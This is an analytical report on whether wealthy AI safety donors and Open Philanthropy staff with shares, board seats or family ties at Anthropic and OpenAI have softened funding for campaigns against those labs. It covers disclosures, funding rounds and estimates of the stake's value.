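# AI safety donors with stakes in frontier AI labs, and whether the stakes soften campaigns against the labs

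## How shares in an AI lab could change what a donor funds

AI safety research and advocacy aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A small number of very rich donors pay for much of this work, and several of them own, or used to own, shares in the companies that build those systems. The shares could make these donors less willing to pay for protests, lawsuits and hostile publicity against the companies.

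A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, here mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A stake means shares in such a company that a person holds directly or has put in a foundation or charitable account. A grantmaker is an organisation that decides which nonprofits receive money, often other people's money. One example is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mostly directs money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. An adversarial campaign is protest, litigation, watchdog work or public pressure that aims to stop, slow or penalise a lab against its wishes.

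Much AI safety work does not oppose the labs. A lab may welcome nonprofit research on how to test its models, even when the results are unflattering. A donor can therefore spend heavily on AI safety and give nothing to campaigns against the labs, so the size of a donor's safety budget does not show whether a stake in a lab has influenced what the donor funds.

Any donor who holds shares in an AI lab and decides on grants that affect the lab has a conflict of interest, which is a private interest or relationship that could bias a decision, or could reasonably be thought to. The conflict alone doesn't show that the shares changed what the donor funded.

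### Four routes from a tie to softer funding

Most obviously, a campaign that hurts the lab can lower the value of the shares, which costs a donor who owns them money. Giving the shares to a foundation removes the personal loss, but the foundation then has less to give away when the price falls, so a donor who cares about its grants still has a reason to want the price to stay high. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. They will not profit personally from a sale, but if they have a say in what the nonprofit funds, they still have an incentive to protect its grant budget. Canelakes (2026) similarly points out in *Voluntary, revocable* that the value of the giving promised by Anthropic, its employees and its founders depends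 on the share price.

Access to a lab and friendships with its staff could also change what a donor funds, even if the donor holds no shares. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). A donor in such a circle may not want to pay for a picket outside a friend's office. A donor who thinks private persuasion works also has a strategic reason to avoid funding one, since it could damage the standing that makes persuasion possible. One commenter under the forum post *Call to demand answers from Anthropic* complained that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement to which many AI safety donors have ties, gives high priority to good relations with AI labs. The complaint could apply to either motive, and the two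 are hard to tell apart from outside.

The third possibility is that a donor's opinion of the lab explains both the shares and the grants. Some donors bought into a lab because they already thought it more careful than its rivals. They would also see little reason to fund attacks on it, and selling the shares would not change that. But a donor's opinion of the lab can also improve after buying, since owners have a motive to interpret news about their company favorably. The donor's opinion before buying is therefore better evidence for this explanation than their current opinion.

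Finally, grantees may hold back because they guess what the donor wants. A nonprofit that depends on one donor's grants can drop a planned campaign against a lab before the donor hears of it, even though the donor might not have objected. Organisations that have not yet received any money also have a reason to avoid offending potential donors. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* described nonprofits preparing to expand in the hope of money from the company's shareholders.

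### What would tell the routes apart

All four routes lead to a shortage of grants for adversarial campaigns, but each should also produce other evidence that helps tell them apart.

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Reluctance grows with the value of the stake and fades after a sale | The donor pays for campaigns that would cut the value of shares still in hand |
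| Access | The donor also spares labs where they have friends or a board seat but no shares, and will fund quiet work that costs a lab money | The donor funds public attacks on labs that friends run |
| Belief | Writings from before the purchase give the same view, and people who share it but own nothing turn down the same campaigns | The donor's opinion of the lab rose only after the purchase |
| Guesswork by grantees | Few hostile proposals reach the donor, and groups with other income criticise the lab more freely | Hostile proposals arrive in number and the donor rejects them |

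The easiest pattern to spot is a donor who owns Anthropic shares and funds campaigns against OpenAI but not Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the shares influence the donor's giving, because the donor may sincerely believe Anthropic is the better company and may have bought the shares for that reason. Campaigns for an industry-wide pause are a better test, because owning a large part of Anthropic is a reason to oppose a rule that binds every lab, while believing Anthropic is the best lab is not a reason on its own. A donor might still refuse to fund such a campaign for other reasons, such as expecting it to fail or provoke a backlash.

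A second test is whether the reluctance grew with Anthropic's valuation. Investors valued the company at $60 billion in January 2025, by Mathews and Goldman's account. It closed its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, at $1.27 trillion, about 21 times as much, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. New share issues mean that an early holder's stake grew by somewhat less, but anyone who kept their shares had far more to lose by the end. If money drives the reluctance, the reluctance should have grown sharply over those 22 months, while a belief that Anthropic is careful need not have changed. However, AI systems also became much more capable in the same period, which could have changed a donor's view of protest regardless of wealth.

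Grantees' guesses about what a donor wants are the hardest of the four influences to check, because the evidence would lie in abandoned drafts and applications that nobody sent. A US private foundation must publish a tax return listing its grants, but the return does not have to include requests it refused. A donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor recommends where the money goes, does not have to disclose which grants came from that account. Testimony from grantees would help, but the grantees with the most to tell may be taking the greatest risk by speaking.

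### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented and describe no actual donor. Suppose a donor holds $5 billion of shares in a lab. A campaign asks the donor for support, and the donor judges that it would add one percentage point to the chance of a government-ordered pause. Suppose also that a pause would halve the lab's value. The expected loss is the size of the stake, times the added probability, times the share of the value lost:

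$5 billion × 0.01 × 0.5 = $25 million

If the campaign needs a $1 million grant, a donor who counts the effect on the shares faces a total cost of $26 million. The $25 million loss on the shares is, however, only half of one percent of a $5 billion stake. By Cameron's figures, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, so a holding worth $5 billion at the close had lost about $740 million since the morning. A donor who can tolerate that will hardly notice $25 million, although losing money to ordinary market movements is different from paying to make a loss more likely.

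Now suppose the donor believes a pause would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. The campaign then reduces that chance by 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, and the donor loses roughly $31 in share value for each. Given those beliefs, the shares should not affect what the donor funds, and letting them do so would go against the donor's own stated values.

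The donor loses half the stake only if the pause happens, which is the campaign's goal. If there is no pause, the shares keep their value, and the donor has the money in the situation where they believe it is needed more. For a donor who intends to give everything away, this makes the $25 million loss less of a deterrent than it first appears.

Still, the stake could affect the donor's decision in at least two ways. First, it could bias the donor's estimate of what a campaign would achieve. Nobody can measure whether a campaign raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point, a tenth of a point, or not at all. A donor who would rather not fund it can settle on a low number in good faith and conclude that the grant isn't worthwhile, without ever thinking about the share price. A donor's sincere statement that money played no part is therefore only modest evidence that it didn't. Second,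 a fall in the stake's value could reduce what the donor can give later. If the donor thinks that $25 million of their own future grants would prevent more harm than the campaign, the loss counts against funding the campaign, even for a donor with no interest in personal wealth. That is a substantial sum in this field. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that invested early in Anthropic, gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

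Some donors think a pause in AI development would do harm by delaying medical advances or letting less careful developers take the lead. These donors have both a financial and a moral reason not to fund campaigns for a pause, so an outsider can't learn much from their refusal about whether the shares influenced them.

Shares in one lab can also encourage a donor to fund campaigns against its rivals. A campaign that hurts only OpenAI might send customers to Anthropic. If it adds one percentage point to the chance that Anthropic's value rises by 10%, a donor with a $5 billion stake in Anthropic gains $5 million in expectation. The same stake would discourage the donor from supporting a general pause.

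### Three predictions from the Effective Altruism Forum

In April 2025, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, raised the possibility that shares in an AI lab could change what a donor funds. The post that began the thread, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), objected that Anthropic's leaders were playing down their links with the movement. Ozzie Gooen estimated in the comments that the Anthropic shares of people aligned with effective altruism might be worth between $5 billion and $30 billion, or more. The commenter, a user named Jason, replied that this created a conflict of interest for the movement as a whole, because its members expected the shareholders to spend the money on shared causes.

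In the comment, Jason described three risks. People in the movement might go easy on Anthropic in their criticism and policy proposals, and they might treat OpenAI more harshly. They might also lose credibility with outsiders, who would expect proof that the movement's proposals were unbiased once they learned of the shares. Jason thought this would be hard to prove in a technical, fast-moving field, and expected companies such as OpenAI to raise the issue if people began to listen to the movement. Jason also warned that people might hesitate to criticise Anthropic because of who their funders are, even if those funders would never have punished them.

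The third prediction does not depend on the other two. Outsiders can discount a group's advice because of its funders' shares even if no grant has ever changed. Something like this happened on 14 September 2026, when Bass (2026), a critic of AI safety groups, posted a long attack on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Bass argued that neither could be independent because their funders' wealth rose and fell with Anthropic's, and even described METR as on Anthropic's payroll. The argument rests on how the groups are funded, not on an evaluation that METR softened, and it does not show that Anthropic pays METR. But a person who already distrusts AI safety groups would probably have found another objection, so one post is weak evidence that the shares reduced the movement's credibility.

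Against the first prediction, an Anthropic employee in the same thread said that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with effective altruism. This is a fair point about the movement's members, but it is weaker evidence about its donors, because people can criticize a company on a forum without funding, while a campaign needs money for staff. Jason suggested some kind of firewall between funders with Anthropic ties and the people who choose the grants, but didn't work out how it would operate.

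### Philanthropic money in Anthropic's early rounds

The concern applies to Anthropic more than to other labs because safety-minded donors were among its first investors. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, a $124 million Series A, on 28 May of that year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gives to AI safety and to campaigns for a pause, led the round. The other investors included James McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, though the announcement did not name them all.

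The Center for Emerging Risk Research is the least familiar of these names and the clearest case of a charity owning part of a lab. It is a Swiss nonprofit, founded in 2019, that took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to an EA Forum entry, and later became Macroscopic Ventures. It makes grants on AI and conflict, among other subjects, and has funded the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Institute for Law and AI. Because it is both the investor and the grantmaker, a fall in Anthropic's value directly reduces its grant budget.

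Anthropic raised much more in its next round, a $580 million Series B led by Sam Bankman-Fried. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of the biggest donors to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, and so did two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who joined this round. The company did not name Moskovitz among the investors this time.

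FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid $500 million for 13.5% of Anthropic in late 2021, as Grigera Naón (2026) recounts in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, so the stake could have influenced Bankman-Fried's giving for only about a year, which is too short to show whether it affected grants for adversarial campaigns.

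By the time the bankruptcy court approved a sale, Anthropic's later fundraising had reduced FTX's stake to about 7.8% of the company, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The estate sold the stake in two parts in 2024. In the first, 24 buyers agreed to pay $884 million for 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of the stake, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International, an Abu Dhabi investment company, bought more than half of those shares for $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street spent $100 million. The remaining 15 million shares sold for about $452 million, at $30 each, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The two sales raised $1.34 billion, some 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and the money went towards repaying customers. Grigera Naón mistakenly gives that total as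 the amount Jane Street spent.

Three philanthropic organisations bought shares in the first sale. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* lists the Ford Foundation at $5 million, the Nathan Cummings Foundation at $1 million, and Omidyar Network at $1.5 million. Omidyar Network is the philanthropic investment arm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Together the three bought just under 250,000 shares, less than 1% of the sale. The buyers named in the second sale were all investment firms or hedge funds.

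These purchases seem to have been motivated more by belief in Anthropic than by money. Omidyar Network cited the company's reputation for safety and accountability, and the trust that has a say in choosing its board. Ford's $5 million was about 0.03% of a $16 billion endowment, too little to put its grant budget at much risk. The three organisations also wanted regular conversations with Anthropic and hoped to raise issues as investors, not only as advocates. But Omidyar Network's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, told ImpactAlpha that they were "under no illusions" about their influence. They accepted that their names might give Anthropic a good reputation it had not earned, and each said it was prepared to sell if the company failed to live up to its stated values.

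## Open Philanthropy's board seats and family ties at OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy had a seat on a frontier lab's board four years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. In March 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, its executive director, joined OpenAI's board and agreed to oversee the lab's safety and governance work jointly with another director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the grant was not an investment and that the organisation had no equity in OpenAI, so any leniency toward the lab in those years would not have come from owning shares in it.

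### The partnership with OpenAI

Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It wanted to get close to one of the few groups outside universities and government trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend.

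The staff also disclosed personal relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These relationships could have influenced the grant, though Open Philanthropy's staff did not spell this out. They had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely on the views of their technical advisers, two of whom, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They did not disclose which advisers they had relied on, or whether Amodei and Christiano had stayed out of the discussion. The two may have made little difference, because Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations before recommending the grant. OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant page before it went online.

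The grant shows that Open Philanthropy already believed in 2017, before Anthropic existed and anyone could own its shares, that working closely with a lab was among the best ways to reduce the risk from AI. If it later avoided funding campaigns against labs, the reason could be this earlier strategy rather than the shares. The grant doesn't show whether the strategy came from an impartial reading of the problem or from living with people who worked at a lab, because those friendships already existed.

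### What the OpenAI seat bought

An early critique, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), argued that OpenAI had got the better of the deal. If the money wasn't meaningful to OpenAI, Hoffman reasoned, the lab must have been getting something else in exchange for the seat, namely a respected AI safety funder's endorsement of OpenAI as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so smaller safety groups could also see where they ranked.

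Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and discussed the matter with Karnofsky gave a fuller defence. The commenter said Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but added that it is hard to prove what any one director changed. The commenter was also unsure what could legally be shared.

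That is a fair point about boards, but the defence lacks an example of a decision that went differently because Karnofsky was there. Open Philanthropy had set itself a stricter test in 2017, when it planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. One of its questions was whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

The same commenter thought the grant had done little harm, because OpenAI would have started anyway and, without the $30 million, would probably have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company somewhat sooner. Another participant disagreed, comparing OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a small chance of producing a breakthrough that would attract investors, so an extra $30 million buys 30 more draws. The participant conceded that the extra draws add little if the lab can get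 much more money elsewhere, and OpenAI's first backers had offered up to $1 billion.

If the money barely mattered, the grant probably didn't speed OpenAI up by much. But that would strengthen Hoffman's objection, because Open Philanthropy would then have contributed mainly its endorsement to the deal.

Mathews and Goldman report that Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. According to one second-hand recollection, he said he had to leave because Daniela Amodei's move to Anthropic had created a conflict of interest. The dates fit, since the Amodeis had left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic. If the recollection is right, Open Philanthropy lost its oversight of OpenAI because of the family tie disclosed in 2017.

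From 2017 to 2021, Open Philanthropy had a board seat and no shares. Those years are a poor test of whether access alone softens a funder, because there was hardly any protest against AI labs for it to fund or refuse. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, dates from 2023 or 2024.

### Karnofsky's marriage and his wife's shares

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in August 2017, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. Amodei worked at OpenAI before becoming Anthropic's president, and through her Karnofsky acquired a financial interest in both companies. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he often began meetings by mentioning this conflict of interest in case the other person didn't know. He also wrote that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares and had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He declined to give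 the size of either holding, saying readers didn't need it to judge his statements.

The pledge reduces the family's personal interest in Anthropic's share price but does not remove it. Even if Amodei honours it in full, she keeps a fifth of her founder's stake, which is a great deal of money.

Karnofsky stepped back from running Open Philanthropy in 2023 and became its director of AI strategy. The following year he left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and that people were confused about this. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He didn't suggest that the marriage had affected a grant.

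In the comments, a reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he would try to reduce the conflict. Karnofsky called it "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or give away all her shares. He said that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights. He added that selling them would barely change his position, because nobody married to a company's president could claim to be impartial about it.

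This answer is persuasive about selling, but it also shows that shares are only part of the problem. If a rule made every donor and grantmaker sell their holdings, Karnofsky's strongest tie to Anthropic would remain.

Karnofsky also pointed out that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. The second claim is harder to accept in full, because much of his work was on "responsible scaling", in which a company commits in advance to protective measures, or to a pause, if its models become dangerous. Anthropic had already adopted such a policy, so promoting the idea was unlikely to cost it much. But Karnofsky also wanted government regulation, almost certainly stricter than what companies impose on themselves, and that could be expensive for Anthropic.

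He had no authority over grants at Carnegie, but he kept his place in Open Philanthropy's governance, at least for a time. An undated version of *Who We Are* lists him on the boards of both its nonprofit and its company. By November 2025 he was on neither, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. He had started work at Anthropic in January 2025, and the two lists don't show whether he was ever an Open Philanthropy director while working there.

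Anthropic did not announce that it had hired Karnofsky, who had spent years deciding how a philanthropist should respond to AI labs. The news came out in February 2025, after he updated his LinkedIn profile and Mathews and Goldman confirmed the job with the company. He was a "member of the technical staff", reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

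Leaving could not undo the influence Karnofsky already had. When he announced his move to Carnegie, Moskovitz replied that 14 years of his and Tuna's giving would have looked very different without Karnofsky, and named AI as an area other advisers probably wouldn't have raised. Karnofsky's views on how to deal with labs were part of the strategy his successors inherited. Recusal can stop a person from voting on a grant, but colleagues may keep applying the same strategy for years.

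### A policy grantmaker on Anthropic's board

Luke Muehlhauser's two roles overlapped more directly. In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that he was both one of Anthropic's four directors and Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy. Anthropic announced in May 2024, in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, that Muehlhauser was stepping down to focus on Open Philanthropy. His Open Philanthropy staff profile from the same month describes him as leading its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. He had worked there since 2015.

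He therefore held both jobs for at least seven months. It is less clear when he joined the board, so the overlap may or may not include grants such as the $5.5 million Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND in April 2023 for research on AI risk.

The critics Politico quoted were more worried about Congress than about protest. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for these fellows to work on AI laws when their backers had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for government licensing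 rules that only the biggest labs could afford to follow.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, answered that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic and that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies most. Levine also denied that money motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees.

The dispute over licensing gives some support to Levine. RAND was a large recipient of Open Philanthropy's money. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licences to Congress, and a RAND researcher circulated a detailed proposal to about 40 congressional staff. Yet Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". This counts against the view that the funder's policy grants simply served the lab. However, a licensing system could still have helped Anthropic against smaller competitors, whatever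 Clark thought of it, and funding a think tank to study regulation is much less hostile than funding a lawsuit.

Seven months after Levine's denial, Muehlhauser resigned from the board. *AI #69* (2024), by the blogger TheZvi, reported his explanation that the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy. Both men may have been sincere, because Levine was talking mainly about money and Muehlhauser about his two jobs. Matheny, who like Muehlhauser had no shares, also left over his policy work. He had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares and choose some of the company's directors, and RAND had vouched for him as financially disinterested. He left in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work.

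TheZvi thought Muehlhauser had given up the wrong job when he resigned from Anthropic's board, since the board seat was probably the more important role. TheZvi also wrote that if sitting on the board was incompatible with arguing for strong regulation, that might suggest something was very wrong at Anthropic. Another reader saw no sign that Open Philanthropy had changed its approach to policy when Muehlhauser left the board, and believed that it mostly funded policy work Anthropic supported, such as research on testing models. If the seat had been holding the funder back, one might expect bolder grants afterwards. But this reader formed that impression within weeks of the resignation, and several other things could also have kept the grants cautious.

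Muehlhauser probably gave up less oversight than TheZvi feared. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) questioned whether the trust could act against the wishes of Anthropic's shareholders, and commenters on the post discussed Muehlhauser's empty seat. The trust was due to gain control of a second board seat that July. Commenters took this to be Muehlhauser's seat, so by resigning in May he gave it up about two months early. The trust could have reappointed him, though, and one commenter wished that his replacement had been someone focused on safety.

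The trust then chose directors with other backgrounds. Kreps, its first choice, ran a data infrastructure company. By April 2026 the board also included Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. None of the directors was from Open Philanthropy. A later commenter on Stein-Perlman's post noted that the trustees were by then Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The commenter thought that foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented on the trust, and the danger of losing control of AI less so.

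The oversight that Open Philanthropy once had at OpenAI and Anthropic has passed to other people. This is arguably an improvement in independence, since a trustee with no grants to give has fewer loyalties to balance. But the directors who replaced the funder's staff have spent less of their careers thinking about how advanced AI could go wrong. Muehlhauser, for example, had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, before he became a grantmaker.

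### What the disclosures left out

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing notes like the one about Karnofsky's housemates and fiancée, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It removed most of the old notes but kept a few online, including the one about OpenAI. Staff still had to report relevant relationships internally before a grant was approved, and the organisation has a written conflict of interest policy. It cited the privacy of staff and grantees as a reason for the change, and argued that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

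The privacy argument has some merit, since most grants are small and most friendships are private matters. But the change came before Anthropic existed, so outsiders never got a routine public record of ties between the funder's staff and the lab where those ties became closest. They had to piece the ties together themselves, and forum users were still listing them for one another years later. For example, Christiano, one of the 2017 housemates, became one of the first five members of Anthropic's trust and is married to Ajeya Cotra, who was a senior AI grantmaker at Open Philanthropy.

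When Open Philanthropy or its staff did disclose a tie, critics used the disclosure to ask useful questions. Because of the 2017 note, readers could ask whether OpenAI's own researchers had helped to recommend the grant to OpenAI. Because Karnofsky was open about his marriage, a stranger asked about the shares, and he replied that they carried voting rights and that his wife wasn't planning to sell them all.

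Outsiders can't tell how the ties affected particular decisions. Between Anthropic's founding and 2023, Karnofsky helped lead Open Philanthropy while married to Anthropic's president. His disclosures establish the conflict and the rough form of the shareholding, but they don't show which AI grants he worked on in that time, whether he stepped aside from any, or whether a proposal critical of Anthropic ever reached him. The same information is missing for Muehlhauser's months on the board. Even a complete list of friendships and marriages would not settle the question without a record of the grants that people with ties considered and turned down.

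### Staff who went to work for Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research into the arguments about AI risk, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should think and behave. He had investigated ideas more than he had chosen grantees, so Anthropic did not gain a grantmaker's power by hiring him. But funder staff who see Anthropic as a possible next employer have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they own no stake in it.

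In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined Anthropic anyway because he thought it was probably doing more good than harm, and that he could help more from inside. He admitted that equity could make him less willing to push for things that hurt the company commercially, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall. He also worried that people might become less willing to criticise Anthropic because so many safety researchers were joining it, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

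Carlsmith had negotiated some freedom to speak. Anthropic would have to approve what he published about his work there, but he could write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure is harder to negotiate away. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but it still criticises Anthropic's former secret non-disparagement agreements, which barred people from speaking ill of the company.

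Readers disagreed about whether such candour was worth much. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, called him a sellout. In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong, one participant who held equity conceded being biased in many ways, by friends, by a stable and prestigious job and by the pleasure of being in the know, but felt sure that the value of the shares accounted for only a tiny fraction of the bias. The comment is more convincing about the other pressures than about money, because the participant had little to gain by admitting to them.

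Some of the staff who left Open Philanthropy went to nonprofits rather than labs. Carlsmith mentions two colleagues from his research team, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who went to Forethought and Redwood Research in 2025. Two well-known moves to Anthropic in one year, Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's, are too few to show that Open Philanthropy had become a route into the company.

Money may soon flow through the same connections in the other direction, from Anthropic's executives to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described the organisation as a favourite of those executives and one of the two main philanthropic vehicles expected for the new AI fortunes. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy could risk annoying Anthropic's leaders because its money came mainly from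 Moskovitz and Tuna. If it comes to rely on donations from those leaders, it will have the same reason to be cautious as any nonprofit hoping for a grant.

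## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Anthropic shares

Open Philanthropy could risk annoying Anthropic's leaders because its funding came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, but part of that fortune was in Anthropic shares. If the couple bought shares only in the $124 million round of May 2021, they paid less than $124 million, since other investors also took part, and those shares were worth billions by the time of the listing.

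Moskovitz also served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine excerpted. Board observers attend meetings, hear the directors' discussions and get to know the executives, so he had access to Anthropic as well as a financial interest in it.

Mike Levine, who had answered Open Philanthropy's critics in 2023, told the Times that the couple gave the shares away in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally from selling them. He declined to name the nonprofit that received them.

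### What the stake is worth

In November 2025, Coacci reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved a $500 million Anthropic stake into a "nonprofit vehicle to reinvest its returns". Bass also valued the stake at $500 million in early 2025, and claimed in September 2026 that it had grown to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. According to Bass, the shares were in Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's private foundation and the main source of the money Coefficient Giving directs.

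The $500 million is plausible, but $7.7 billion is probably too high for the middle of 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to the research firm Sacra, and at $965 billion in the round that *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported on 1 June 2026. A $500 million stake that grew by the same factor of 15.7 would be worth $7.8 billion, so Bass may have calculated the $7.7 billion this way. But the stake would have grown less than the valuation because Anthropic issued new shares. It raised $13 billion in September 2025 and $65 billion in the 2026 round, and allowing for those two rounds alone reduces the estimate to about $6.8 billion.

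The table applies the same method to other dates, on the assumptions that the stake was worth $500 million in March 2025, that the nonprofit has sold none of it, and that each valuation includes the money just raised. From the listing onwards, the figures also account for the roughly $80 billion that Anthropic raised by going public. They leave out other new shares, such as those issued to staff, so the true values are probably somewhat lower.

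| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Estimated value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $1.4 billion |
| February 2026 | about $350 billion | $2.6 billion |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 19 November 2026, first day's close | $1.27 trillion | $8.4 billion |
| 28 November 2026 | about $1 trillion | $6.6 billion |

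The valuations for September 2025 and February 2026 come from Sacra, the first day's close from Cameron, and the last valuation from Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Nolan puts the first day's close much higher, at $1.76 trillion, which would make the stake worth nearly $12 billion. Cameron's figure fits the other evidence better, because the Associated Press reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the debut and the shares fell 13% between the opening and the close, which gives about $1.3 trillion.

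By all of these estimates, the couple's nonprofit owns less than 1% of Anthropic. The stake is very valuable for a charity, but far too small to give the nonprofit any control over the company.

### Whether Good Ventures holds the shares

Private foundations must list their investments in their tax returns, so a return covering early 2025 would show whether Good Ventures received the stake. The latest return on ProPublica's page of the foundation's filings, *Good Ventures Foundation*, covers the year to June 2024, which ended at least six months too early. So Bass's claim that the foundation holds the shares is unconfirmed.

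Bass also claims that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio, and the older returns allow a rough check. Good Ventures had total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024. A $500 million stake would have been about 6% of the new total when it arrived. If the other assets had stayed the same until June 2026, the stake would have grown to about 46% of the total, or 49% using Bass's $7.7 billion valuation of the stake. The shares could therefore be most of the portfolio, but only if the other assets had shrunk, for example because the foundation had been giving them away.

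Coacci reported that the couple had put $10 billion into their foundation, Good Ventures, by November 2025. That total could include the Anthropic shares, which were then worth perhaps $1.4 billion. But the foundation could also have reached $10 billion without them, since it had received $1.9 billion in new contributions in the year to June 2023 and $801 million the year after.

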